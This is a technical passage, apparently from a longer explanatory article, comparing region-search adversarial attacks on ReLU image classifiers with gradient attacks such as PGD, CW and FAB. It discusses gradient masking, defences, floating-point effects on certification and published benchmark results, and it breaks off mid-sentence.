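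Several tools run a quick attack before they attempt a proof. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that came ninth, runs PGD and then computes bounds without branching. NNV, which came fifth, tests a fixed number of sample inputs before it computes the network's possible outputs. Agate runs an attack and a proof search in parallel. SobolBox relies almost entirely on attack. It spreads sample points evenly through the allowed inputs and refines the most promising ones. None of the 13 descriptions includes random sampling of linear regions, which Croce and Hein use.

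α,β-CROWN won in 2026. Its main method is still branch and bound over unit states, with a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also turns its bounding calculations into attacks, by running PGD from the inputs that those calculations produce. Vibecheck, which came second, combines similar techniques. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

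For some networks, better bounds have already removed the need for stronger attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks from the 2017 mixed-integer experiments, both trained for certified robustness. After the standard attacks and α,β-CROWN, one network had no undecided images and the other had one.

The 2026 rules are also stricter about what counts as a counterexample. The input must satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers run it through a fixed version of the network software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. This matters for minimal perturbations because they put the input on the decision boundary, where a rounding error can change the class.

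The benchmarks include image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and a VGG-16 network with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. The organisers set these networks as problems, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. Parameter counts can also mislead about difficulty. One benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide up the input space directly instead of branching on the units. This doesn't work for images, which have thousands of inputs.

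## Why flattened gradients do not stop a region search, and what does

PGD follows the gradient of a loss, and a defence can flatten or distort that gradient while leaving every adversarial example in place. A region search instead solves an optimization program within each linear region it visits, and the solution changes only if the decision boundary or the polytopes change.

### Masked gradients and moved boundaries

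The toy network's margin is 2 − h1 − 2·h2, and the minimal ℓ2 perturbation of the test input (0.5, 0.5) has length 1.118. Multiplying both logits by 1,000 makes every slope of the margin 1,000 times steeper but doesn't change the margin's sign at any input, so the minimal perturbation still has length 1.118. Raising the constant in the original margin from 2 to 3 moves the boundary, and the nearest adversarial point becomes (1.2, 1.9), at a distance of 1.565. A region search would correctly find no gain in robustness from the scaling and a 40% gain from the larger constant. PGD might fail more often after either change, so its failures alone don't show which kind of change a defence has made.

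Several other changes do not affect the answer to a region program. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the margins. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, changes neither the network's output nor the unit's border, because ReLU(αt) = α·ReLU(t). If a defence applies an increasing function to all the logits at the end, the attacker can remove it and work on the original logits.

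In 2018, Croce and Hein attributed this resistance to both their random exploration and the geometry, but they tested no defence designed to mask gradients. The 2019 experiments added networks trained for provable robustness, but still no such defence. The best evidence from those experiments came by accident, from an MNIST network adversarially trained in ℓ∞, on which gradient attacks greatly overestimated ℓ2 robustness. The argument is simple enough to check by hand for particular kinds of masking.

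### Multiplying the logits by 1,000

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class. Its gradient is −1/(1 + e^m) times the gradient of m. At the toy network's test input, m is 1.5 and the loss gradient has length 0.182.

Multiplying by 1,000 makes m 1,500 and gives the gradient a length of 1,000/(1 + e^1500), or about 10⁻⁶⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in 64-bit arithmetic is about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the computer stores the gradient as zero. PGD then has no direction to step in and returns its starting point.

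Rounding also makes the gradient zero, and at a much smaller margin. Software usually computes the gradient from p − 1, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. Multiplying the toy network's logits by 12 would therefore stop PGD at the test input. With the factor of 1,000, a random restart helps only if it lands where the unscaled margin is below about 0.017.

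In the region program, the decision inequality for the test input's own region changes from x1 − 2 ≥ 0 to 1,000·(x1 − 2) ≥ 0, and the same points satisfy both. The same is true in the other regions. The larger coefficients could slow a numerical solver, but rescaling the decision inequality removes the problem.

Defensive distillation divides the logits by a temperature T before the softmax during training, then drops the division afterward. If T is 100, the network has to learn logits about 100 times as large to be equally confident. At test time the softmax receives those large logits directly, and the cross-entropy gradient can round to zero. CW has little trouble with distillation because it works on logits. If the logits are 1,000 times larger, a λ 1,000 times smaller gives exactly the same objective, and CW already searches for a workable λ.

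The problem recurred in a defense that came after distillation. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network that Pang and colleagues had trained with a new loss instead of cross-entropy, and without adversarial training. Pang and colleagues had reported 31.4% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and noted that PGD on the cross-entropy loss was a much weaker attack than PGD on their own loss.

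| Attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on cross-entropy | ε/10 | 90.2% |
| PGD on cross-entropy | ε/2 | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/10 | 12.9% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | ε/2 | 2.5% |
| FAB | none | 0.3% |

The division does not change the network's decisions, so the fall from 90.2% to 12.9% comes entirely from removing gradient masking. A better step size removed most of the remaining 12.9%. FAB, which Croce and Hein introduce in the same paper, needed neither correction, and its result shows that the new loss alone had given almost no robustness.

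### Numerical error in less extreme cases

Few networks have logits a million times too large, and *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies how much harm rounding and underflow do on more typical defences. Before an attack has succeeded, the useful part of the cross-entropy gradient raises the best rival's logit relative to the current class's. Multiplying the logits by c gives this part the weight c·(1 − p), where p is now the current class's probability after scaling. The weight is small if c is too large, because 1 − p then vanishes, or if c itself is too small. The fixed error of floating-point arithmetic is then large by comparison.

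Yu and colleagues therefore set c to t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, and choose the t that maximizes the weight. For two classes, this t solves t = 1 + e^(−t), which gives about 1.28. With more classes, t depends on all the logits, so the attack recomputes it at every step. Since Δ grows in proportion to the logits, any constant factor a defender applies to them cancels. Rescaling therefore doesn't stop PGD with this loss, just as it doesn't stop a region search, although PGD still descends a loss over inputs.

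They ran PGD for 100 steps with each loss on 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ∞. On 14 of them, the rescaled loss lowered measured robust accuracy by between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points compared with cross-entropy. On the remaining network, which used a defence called neural level sets, robust accuracy fell from 79.12% with cross-entropy to 40.12% with the rescaled loss. A simpler loss, the difference between two logits, gave about the same result on that network, 40.07%.

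These gains can't all be credited to smaller rounding errors, because rescaling also changes how much weight the loss gives to each rival class. For a network trained with MMA, PGD with the rescaled loss still left 47.05% robust accuracy, while AutoAttack lowered it to 39.76%. On the images that account for this difference, PGD failed because it followed a bad path through the input space, not because its gradients vanished.

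### FAB: gradients with the same protection

FAB, short for Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, searches for a minimal perturbation as a region search does, but follows gradients to get there. Each iteration works as follows:

1. At the current point, divide each rival's margin by the norm of the margin's gradient, as DeepFool does, and pick the rival with the smallest result. Its estimated decision boundary is a flat surface.
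2. Find the nearest point on that surface to the current point, and also the nearest point on it to the original input x. Both must stay within the pixel range.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, extending both steps slightly past the surface (by 5% on MNIST and CIFAR-10). The nearer the current point is to the surface, the less weight x's projection gets. On those datasets its weight never exceeds 10%.
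4. If the class has changed, keep the new point if it is the closest to x so far. Then go a tenth of the way back towards x and continue from there.

After the last iteration, FAB interpolates three times on the line between x and its best point to get closer to the boundary.

Step 2 keeps FAB's search close to x, and DeepFool has no such step. The backward move in step 4 lets FAB follow the boundary and shorten the perturbation, while DeepFool stops as soon as it finds an adversarial example. FAB also computes the projection exactly within the pixel range, while DeepFool computes it without that constraint and clips the pixels afterwards.

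FAB has no step size for a defence to disrupt, and Croce and Hein prove that it returns the same result if a defender multiplies all logits by a positive constant or adds a constant to all of them. In step 1, a factor of 1,000 multiplies both the margin and its gradient, so it cancels in their ratio. It also cancels in the equation of the flat surface, and therefore in both projections. An added constant disappears when one logit is subtracted from another.

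FAB computes a gradient at every iteration, yet rescaling does not affect it. This weakens the case that region search is robust because it is gradient-free. Both methods measure progress by distance to an affine decision boundary instead of by the value of a loss.

FAB also did slightly better than the Linear Region attack. Over 30 combinations of network and ℓ2 radius on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB with 100 restarts left an average robust accuracy of 35.6%, compared with 37.0% for the Linear Region attack. FAB was never more than 1.6 percentage points behind the best attack for each combination, while the Linear Region attack was once 13.6 points behind. FAB also takes less computation, so it is the better choice for an evaluator who only needs resistance to badly scaled logits.

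### When the unit that matters is off

A gradient of normal size can still lead an attack to the wrong place, as when PGD can't activate the toy network's second unit. With ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.2, PGD moves straight right from (0.5, 0.5) and stops on the edge of the ball at (1.7, 0.5), with a margin of 0.3, although the ball contains adversarial points just beyond (1, 1.5).

No rescaling of the loss helps here, and FAB gets stuck too. It steps to the right from the test input, then moves back and forth across x1 = 2 without changing x2, and returns a perturbation of length 1.5. Croce and Hein write that FAB "does not suffer from gradient masking", which is true of masking by scale but too broad as a general statement.

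Random restarts solve the problem in two dimensions. About 24% of the ball has x2 above 1, so at least one of ten PGD restarts succeeds about 94% of the time. FAB restarts from points on a circle around x whose radius is half the distance to the best adversarial example it has found, and roughly a quarter of these restarts succeed.

In 784 dimensions, a random restart has almost no chance of turning on one particular unit. The toy unit's border is 0.5 from the center of a ball of radius 1.2, or 42% of the radius. A random point in a 784-dimensional ball lies beyond a border at that relative distance with probability below 10⁻³⁰, because almost all of its distance from the center is in directions that don't affect the unit. In practice, gradient steps switch many units on and off, so PGD is seldom this limited. Still, this explains why thousands of restarts can add less than expected.

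The same arithmetic applies to the random samples of a region search, so the starting point matters a great deal. The 2018 attack starts from DeepFool's result, so a defence that misleads DeepFool could leave it in a poor neighbourhood. Croce and colleagues start from a training image of the rival class, where many of the units that favour that class are probably already on. This gives their attack an advantage over one that has to find those units from x, but the advantage comes from the starting point rather than from the convex programs. A gradient attack that minimises distance could start there too.

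### What penalties on slope and curvature can change

Some smoothness defences penalise the size of the loss gradient, or the curvature of the loss, during training. Inside one linear region, the logits of a ReLU network have no curvature for such a penalty to reduce. The cross-entropy loss is still curved there, because it applies an exponential and a logarithm to the logits.

For two classes, the gradient of the loss has length (1 − p)·‖∇m‖, and the greatest curvature of the loss inside a region is p·(1 − p)·‖∇m‖². Training can lower both by making the network more confident, without moving the boundary. The toy network's test input shows by how much:

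| Logits multiplied by | Margin | Length of loss gradient | Curvature of loss | Minimal ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 1.118 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.095 | 0.181 | 1.118 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.0028 | 0.014 | 1.118 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.000003 | 0.00003 | 1.118 |

At a factor of 5, the gradient is 66 times shorter, but the nearest adversarial example is at exactly the same distance as before. The curvature rises slightly at first, then collapses too.

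A penalty on the gradient of the logits has the opposite loophole, because halving all the logits halves that gradient and again leaves the boundary in place. The margin divided by the length of its gradient matters instead, since rescaling the logits does not change it. If training raises this ratio at x, the boundary that x's own affine function predicts moves further away. A closer adversarial example may still lie in another region with a steeper slope, as it does in the toy network.

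A penalty can also act on the borders, where the slope jumps. Ordinary second derivatives don't capture these jumps, because they depend only on the slope infinitesimally close to x, and x is almost never exactly on a border. A penalty that compares the gradient at x with the gradient a short step away can capture them, but only if the step is long enough to cross a border. From the toy network's test input, a step of 0.3 in the direction of x2 leaves the margin gradient at (−1, 0). A step of 0.6 crosses the second unit's border and changes the gradient to (−1, −2). Training to reduce that difference could shrink the jump or move the border farther from x, and either change could move the decision boundary.

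A smoothness penalty may therefore produce gradient masking, real robustness or both. An evaluator who measures robust accuracy with PGD on cross-entropy will count both as robustness. Under a region search, measured robustness increases only if the perturbations the search finds get longer, although this may overstate the gain if the search misses the regions with the shortest adversarial perturbations.

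### Output layers that make gradient descent oscillate

Abrupt changes of slope in a network can also hinder gradient descent. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (Grindstaff, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) examines a layer that Pasque and colleagues placed at the end of an image classifier. For each class j, the layer adds a learned number w_ji to each output y_i of the previous layer, then subtracts the smallest result from the largest. The difference measures a distance to the class, and the network predicts the nearest class. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack's success rate against such networks dropped significantly when the attack used ordinary gradient descent.

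Grindstaff and colleagues trace this to sparse gradients. A maximum passes the gradient only to its largest entry, and a minimum only to its smallest. The comparison of two classes therefore depends on at most four outputs of the previous layer at a time. A step that improves those four may worsen a fifth, which then becomes the largest or smallest, and the next step may reverse the last one. As a small example, they minimise the larger of x1² + 2·x2 and x1² − 2·x2, which has its minimum at (0, 0). Near the minimum, the slope in x2 flips between about 2 and −2 while the slope in x1 approaches zero, and gradient descent was still oscillating after 100 steps. They propose a modified gradient descent that uses more than the four entries, and report a higher success rate on MNIST.

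Maxima and minima are piecewise affine, so in principle a region search can handle this layer as it handles max-pooling. For each class, it records which entry is the largest and which is the smallest, and adds inequalities that keep them so. With ten classes and ten outputs in the previous layer, that makes 18 inequalities per class and 180 in all, few compared with the thousands from the hidden units. Inside the resulting polytope, the difference between two classes' scores is affine, and the search cannot oscillate because the program enforces all the inequalities at once.

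The layer adds regions to search. Grindstaff and colleagues prove that with ten outputs, the surface between two classes has at most 1,153 flat pieces in output space, and each may correspond to many pieces in image space. They didn't try a region search, so its advantage here follows from the structure of the layer but hasn't been tested experimentally.

### Networks without linear regions

The argument requires the network to be affine on each polytope, and many current networks aren't. GELU and SiLU, two popular activation functions, resemble a ReLU with its corner rounded off. SiLU multiplies its input t by 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and GELU multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Neither is a straight line on any interval, so a network that uses them generally has no linear regions. V and a would describe the network exactly only at the point where the attack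 computed them.

Smooth activations also remove one reason to use region search, which is that ReLU units with negative inputs pass no gradient. The toy network's second unit receives −0.5 at the test input, where ReLU has slope 0, SiLU has slope 0.26 and GELU has slope 0.13. With SiLU or GELU, PGD would get some signal that x2 matters, although the signal weakens for units whose inputs are far below zero.

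Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation at inference computes the mean and standard deviation of a layer's activations afresh for every input. If all the activations move twice as far from their mean, the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to prevent division by zero. An affine function can be unaffected by such scaling throughout a polytope only if it is constant there.

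Softmax attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies values by weights computed from queries and keys, and all three are functions of the input. The weights contain exponentials, and even without them the result would be a product of three input-dependent terms, which is not piecewise linear. A typical transformer also uses layer normalisation and a smooth activation, so it has no linear regions for a region search to enumerate.

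Dividing each image by its own standard deviation causes the same problem even in an ordinary ReLU network. Croce and colleagues replaced this step in their 2019 test, so their result applies to the modified network. The division would be harmless in a ReLU network without biases, because it would divide every logit by the same number and leave the prediction unchanged. With biases, the logits no longer scale in proportion to the input.

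An attacker could approximate each smooth function with short straight segments, solve region programs for the approximation, and test the results on the real network to rule out false adversarial examples. But the attacker would lose the guarantee that each program finds the closest adversarial example in its region, and every extra segment would add more regions.

### k-winners-take-all networks

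A k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the others to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed it in 2019 as a replacement for the ReLU that would make gradients useless to an attacker. The layer's output can jump whenever one unit overtakes another and enters the top k. In a wide layer, even a tiny change to the image can alter which units are in the top k, so an attacker can learn very little about nearby points from the gradient at one point.

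These networks are still affine wherever the set of winners stays the same. Suppose a layer has two units that receive x and 1 − x, and keeps only the larger value. The margin is twice the second unit's output, minus the first's. Below x = 0.5, the second unit wins and the margin is 2·(1 − x). Above 0.5, the first unit wins and the margin is −x. At x = 0.5, the margin jumps from 1 to −0.5 without passing through zero.

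At the input x = 0.3, the margin is 1.4 and its slope is −2. DeepFool would predict that the class changes after a move of 0.7, but it changes after 0.2. The program for the region above x = 0.5 correctly gives 0.2. So the formula for one region still works despite the discontinuity, but it needs more inequalities. Each winner must stay above each loser, so a layer that keeps 100 of its 1,000 units needs 90,000 inequalities. Adding one variable for a threshold between winners and losers reduces this to 1,000.

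The search between regions is affected more, because the 2019 sampling scheme assumes that the decision boundary continues from one region into the next, and jumps everywhere undermine that assumption. Each program covers only a small polytope and may return a point barely different from the sample used to select that polytope. The final check is also less reliable, because lengthening the perturbation by 1% can cross another jump and restore the original class.

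Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence in 2020 by evaluating the network at many random points around the current image and using the estimated overall trend as a gradient. Averaging over these points largely cancels the individual jumps and leaves the underlying slope towards another class. A region search instead describes one region exactly and ignores the trend across its neighbours, though that trend is more useful on networks with dense discontinuities.

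### Random and rounded inputs

Some defences apply a random transformation to the image, such as added noise or a random crop, before the network receives it. The classifier then has no fixed set of linear regions, because each draw gives a different function of the original image. A perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next.

An attacker can draw a fixed sample of the random transformations and average the logits over it. If each transformation is affine, the average is still piecewise affine, but with 20 draws and a network of 10,000 hidden units, each region has 200,000 inequalities. The solution minimises the perturbation for those 20 draws only. The attacker then has to measure how often it works on new draws, and the definition of "the smallest perturbation that changes the class" has to include a success rate.

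Rounding the input does stop a region search, because it removes the slope from the function itself, whereas inflated logits only hide a slope that the region program can still use. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of 8 levels. The network's output is then constant on each small box of images that round to the same values, so the gradient and V are zero almost everywhere. A region program can only determine whether the class changes on the whole box or on none of it, and an MNIST image has about 10⁷⁰⁸ such boxes.

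Attackers usually get around this by solving the program for the network without the rounding, then checking the candidate with the rounding restored. Gradient attacks use the same approach. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* runs the real preprocessing on the forward pass and substitutes a differentiable approximation when it computes the gradient. For random defences, it averages gradients over many draws. A region search that used these methods would no longer be exact for the defended classifier, so it would lose much of its advantage over gradient attacks.

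### Floating-point error

Computers store real numbers with limited precision, so even an ordinary ReLU network is only approximately affine on each region. This matters most on the decision boundary, where the solution of a region program lies.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, show that rounding can produce contradictory results for the same image. They trained an MNIST network with 100 hidden units and attacked it in very small steps, recomputing the affine function of the current linear region at each one. The attack found adversarial versions of 9,671 images. They then used a mixed-integer verifier to check whether the network was robust at exactly the distance of each adversarial example. For 1,531 of the images, or 15.8%, the verifier certified robustness although the attack had already found a counterexample.

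A second network, trained so that its hidden weights and biases were all positive, gave 60.8%. That network is artificial, so the lower figure is the better guide. Both results also use distances rounded by the computer. In their tests on linear classifiers, Jin and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which counts a violation only if an upper bound on the true distance lies within the certified radius. On random classifiers, the success rate levelled off at about 50% under the looser standard and about 5% under the stricter one.

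Jin and colleagues recommend calculating certified radii with interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, so that the lower end of the interval is a valid certificate. On the random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius isn't sound, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and the length of the calculation. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000.

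For an attack, the consequences are milder. The final check on the real network catches false successes, although the same image may still get a different label on other hardware if its margin is close to zero. In one of the MNIST examples, the error in the certified radius was in the 13th decimal place, too small to affect robust accuracy at the radii evaluators normally test. Because of such errors, when a region search and a mixed-integer solver agree on the "exact" minimal perturbation, they agree only to within the tolerance of their solvers.

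## How region search compared with gradient-based attacks

Region search usually found shorter perturbations than the leading gradient attacks of 2018 and 2019. The margin was small on most networks but huge on one MNIST network. A gradient attack published in 2020 then outperformed region search, including on that MNIST network, with far less computation.

### Two networks with known minimal perturbations

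Croce and Hein could check rLR-QP against exact answers only on two tiny MNIST networks, one with 50 hidden units and the other with hidden layers of 50 and 15 units. They used a mixed-integer program to compute the minimal ℓ2 perturbation for each of the first 50 test images, then divided the length of each attack's perturbation by the length of the minimal one. A ratio of 1 means the attack found the minimum.

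| Attack | 50 units: mean ratio | Largest ratio | 50 + 15 units: mean ratio | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rLR-QP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CW | 1.027 | 1.455 | 1.069 | 1.452 |
| L-BFGS | 1.275 | 2.294 | 1.018 | 1.346 |
| DeepFool | 1.123 | 1.606 | 1.143 | 1.595 |

On the first network, CW came close to the minimum for about 70% of the images. Its mean was 1.027, but on a few images its perturbation was much too long, by as much as 45%.

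rLR-QP took about two seconds per image on the first network and under half a second on the second. The mixed-integer program took more than 1,000 seconds, although Croce and Hein had reimplemented it themselves and say their version may have been slow.

### Eighteen fully connected networks

The main 2018 experiments used networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units each. Croce and Hein trained each size on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, once normally and once with ℓ2 adversarial training. They did not have the exact minimum perturbations for these networks, so they divided the length of CW's perturbation by that of rLR-QP's. A ratio above 1 favours rLR-QP. "Shorter" in the table is the share of images on which rLR-QP found the shorter perturbation.

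| Dataset | Hidden layers | Ordinary training: mean ratio | Shorter | Adversarial training: mean ratio | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1.029 | 94.4% | 1.066 | 83.3% |
| MNIST | 5 | 1.021 | 89.3% | 1.013 | 75.1% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.989 | 47.8% | 0.997 | 67.7% |
| Traffic signs | 1 | 1.064 | 91.0% | 1.065 | 94.5% |
| Traffic signs | 5 | 1.034 | 79.7% | 1.036 | 80.1% |
| Traffic signs | 10 | 1.023 | 76.6% | 1.016 | 68.4% |
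| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1.090 | 98.3% | 1.080 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 1.082 | 96.0% | 1.065 | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.073 | 86.4% | 1.079 | 86.4% |

On 16 of the 18 networks, CW's perturbations were between 1.3% and 9.0% longer on average than region search's. The two exceptions are the ten-layer MNIST networks. On the normally trained one, the attacks nearly tied. CW's perturbations were about 1% shorter on average, and each attack found the shorter perturbation on roughly half of the images.

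On the adversarially trained network, the mean ratio was 0.997, but CW found no adversarial example for 61 of the 500 images. Croce and Hein left these images out of the average because there was no CW perturbation to measure. The omission makes CW look better than it was, since an evaluator who relied on CW would have counted all 61 images as robust. rLR-QP found an adversarial example for every image, so Croce and Hein reasonably say that CW beat rLR-QP on only one of the 18 networks.

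Averaging the ratios also introduces a bias in favour of rLR-QP. Suppose there are two images, and each attack finds a perturbation half as long as the other's on one of them. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is 1.25, although the attacks did equally well. The bias is small when most ratios are close to 1, but it could account for part of an advantage of 1% or 2%. The share of images each attack won doesn't have this bias, and it favours rLR-QP on 17 of the 18 networks.

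Those shares fall with depth on every dataset. This could be because a search of at most 1,531 regions covers a smaller part of a deeper network, or because Croce and Hein restricted the search to one rival class on the five- and ten-layer networks. On individual images, each attack sometimes found a much longer perturbation than the other. CW's perturbation was once only 27% as long as rLR-QP's on the ten-layer MNIST network with adversarial training, and once five times as long on a ten-layer traffic-sign network.

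The paper also reports average gains over DeepFool of 5% to 111%, but these are weaker evidence of the search's quality because rLR-QP started from DeepFool's result and could hardly do worse.

### Nine convolutional networks in 2019

Croce and colleagues evaluated the Linear Region attack by robust accuracy instead of perturbation length. They used three convolutional networks for each of the same three datasets: one trained normally, one trained adversarially in ℓ2 and one trained adversarially in ℓ∞. They attacked the first 500 test images at five ℓ2 radii per network, which gives 45 comparisons.

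The gradient-based attacks were DeepFool, CW with up to 100,000 iterations, and PGD with either one start or 10,000. PGD took 40 steps per start, with a step size of a quarter of the radius. The comparison included 10,000 starts because PGD had recently needed that many to break a defence.

For each comparison, Croce and colleagues took the lowest robust accuracy that any attack reached and measured how far above it each attack ended. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, with the largest gap in brackets:

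| Dataset | PGD, 10,000 starts | CW, 100,000 iterations | DeepFool | Linear Region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.1 (50.4) | 16.8 (61.2) | 31.4 (90.0) | 0.5 (5.0) |
| Traffic signs | 2.4 (12.6) | 1.7 (4.2) | 6.4 (11.4) | 0 (0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (20.4) | 0.4 (1.8) | 8.1 (12.2) | 0.6 (1.4) |

On the traffic signs, the Linear Region attack produced the lowest robust accuracy in all 15 comparisons, although PGD tied with it in four. Its gains over the best rival attack were modest, at most 4.2 percentage points. The largest gain was on the ℓ∞-trained network at radius 1.25, where robust accuracy was 11.4% under CW and 7.2% under the Linear Region attack.

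The very large gaps on MNIST come from the ℓ∞-trained network. It was a public model that Mądry and colleagues had released as a challenge to attackers, and it classified 98.4% of the test images correctly without any perturbation. Robust accuracy fell as follows:

| ℓ2 radius | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | CW, 100,000 iterations | DeepFool | Linear Region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
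| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 94.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 90.4% | 0.4% |
| 3.0 | 65.8% | 6.4% | 46.8% | 84.8% | 0.0% |

At radius 2.0, the ℓ∞-trained network still correctly classified more than half of the 500 images under the best competing attack, but only 16 under the Linear Region attack. The normally trained MNIST network had a robust accuracy of 0.2% at that radius, so ℓ∞ training had given almost no protection against ℓ2 perturbations of this size. An evaluator using PGD with 10,000 restarts would have concluded that it gave substantial protection.

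The comparison left out some strong attacks, however. Croce and colleagues note that Schott and colleagues had already attacked the same network with 11 methods of various kinds and, by taking the best result for each image, had reduced robust accuracy to about 35% at radius 1.5. The Linear Region attack improved on this by 9 points, much less than its 49-point lead over PGD at the same radius.

### Why gradients mislead on the ℓ∞-trained network

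Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained a network of the same design against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 and inspected its first layer. They found that it had learned threshold filters of the form

ReLU(α·(x − 0.3)), with α > 0.

Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with value 0. An ℓ∞ attack can raise them to at most 0.3, where the filter still outputs zero, so the filter completely blocks changes to the background. This gives real ℓ∞ robustness, and PGD in ℓ∞ doesn't miss a hidden step in the filter's output, because no such step is within its reach.

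An ℓ2 attack can concentrate its perturbation on a few pixels. For example, a perturbation of length 2.0 can raise 11 black pixels to 0.6, well past the threshold. But the filter's slope is zero for every pixel value below 0.3, so the gradient at the clean image doesn't show that raising a black pixel would have any effect. Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss, which resembled a step function, flat up to the threshold and then suddenly high.

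Random restarts rarely get past the thresholds either, because they spread the perturbation over all 784 pixels. At length 2.0, only about one start in a hundred raises any pixel by more than 0.3. At length 3.0, a typical start raises one or two pixels that far, which fits the sharp fall in robust accuracy to 6.4% under 10,000 restarts. But the thresholds can't explain everything, because at length 1.5 restarts still lowered robust accuracy from 88.6% to 74.8%, even though almost no random start would cross one.

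The Linear Region attack avoids the problem because it starts near a training image of another class. Pixels that are black in the test image may be bright there, and their filters may already be on.

Other attacks that don't follow the loss gradient also exposed the weakness. Tramèr and Boneh used the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. When their ℓ2 attacks included it, their own ℓ∞-trained network had only 11.3% robust accuracy at radius 2.0, compared with 8.5% for a normally trained one.

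Adversarial training can also produce this masking in the norms it trains on. When Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, it learned the same thresholds and appeared to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%. Networks trained on ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks alone seemed to become genuinely robust in the norm they trained on.

The mechanism depends on images with large areas of exactly black pixels, so it should matter much less for photographs. On the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, PGD again did badly in ℓ2, leaving 32.4% accuracy at radius 1.25 even with 10,000 restarts. But CW left 12.0% and the Linear Region attack 13.0%, so CW was enough to show that PGD had failed.

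### Where gradient attacks did as well or better

The Linear Region attack's worst result is the 5.0-point gap in the MNIST row of the summary table. On the ℓ2-trained network at radius 2.5, PGD with 10,000 starts reduced accuracy to 36.6%, while the Linear Region attack reduced it to 41.6%. PGD also did better on this network at radii 2.0 and 3.0, by 0.8 and 1.6 points. Mądry-style training against ℓ2 attacks had left the network with useful ℓ2 gradients, which PGD exploited with many restarts.

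On CIFAR-10, CW did slightly better than the Linear Region attack, averaging 0.4 points above the lowest result compared with 0.6. The difference is about one image per comparison, since each of the 500 images counts for 0.2 points. Croce and colleagues suggest that these networks are so easy to attack that even weak methods find nearly minimal perturbations. If so, the networks are a poor test of which attack is best.

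The largest network was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 2,883,593 units. Croce and colleagues attacked only 100 images, on a normally trained version and an ℓ∞-trained version, and gave PGD 1,000 starts because 10,000 would have taken too much computation. They left out CW because it gave no meaningful results with its default settings. In ten comparisons, the Linear Region attack produced lower robust accuracy in five, PGD did in three, and they tied in two. The Linear Region attack's largest lead was three images, and PGD never led by more than that. Region search could run on a network of this size, but the results give little reason to prefer it there.

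### Running times

Croce and colleagues timed the attacks for 500 images on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, using one graphics card:

| Attack | Total time | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | under 1 minute | under 0.12 seconds |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 18 hours per radius | 2.2 minutes per radius |
| CW, 100,000 iterations | 55 hours | 6.6 minutes |
| Linear Region attack, 3 starting points | 150 hours | 18 minutes |

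PGD has to run again for each radius, while a single run of any of the other three attacks gives the robust accuracy at every radius. PGD would take about 90 hours for the five radii in the experiment, and the Linear Region attack took less than twice that.

Cutting CW's full 55-hour run to a tenth of the iterations raised its average gap on CIFAR-10 only from 0.37 to 0.45 points. The Linear Region attack used many times more computation than this shorter run and did slightly worse on the same dataset. At 18 minutes per image, the attack would take about four months on one card to process all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

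In 2019, region search was worth the extra time if an evaluator suspected that gradient attacks were failing. Croce and colleagues recommended it mainly for its worst-case performance. Across the nine networks, its result was never more than 5.0 points above the best, while every other attack was at least 50 points above the best on at least one network.

### FAB on the same networks

That recommendation was soon out of date. In 2020, Croce and Hein published FAB, the gradient attack that estimates the decision boundary and keeps pulling its search back towards the original image. They included the Linear Region attack as a baseline and ran both on the same MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, robust accuracy was:

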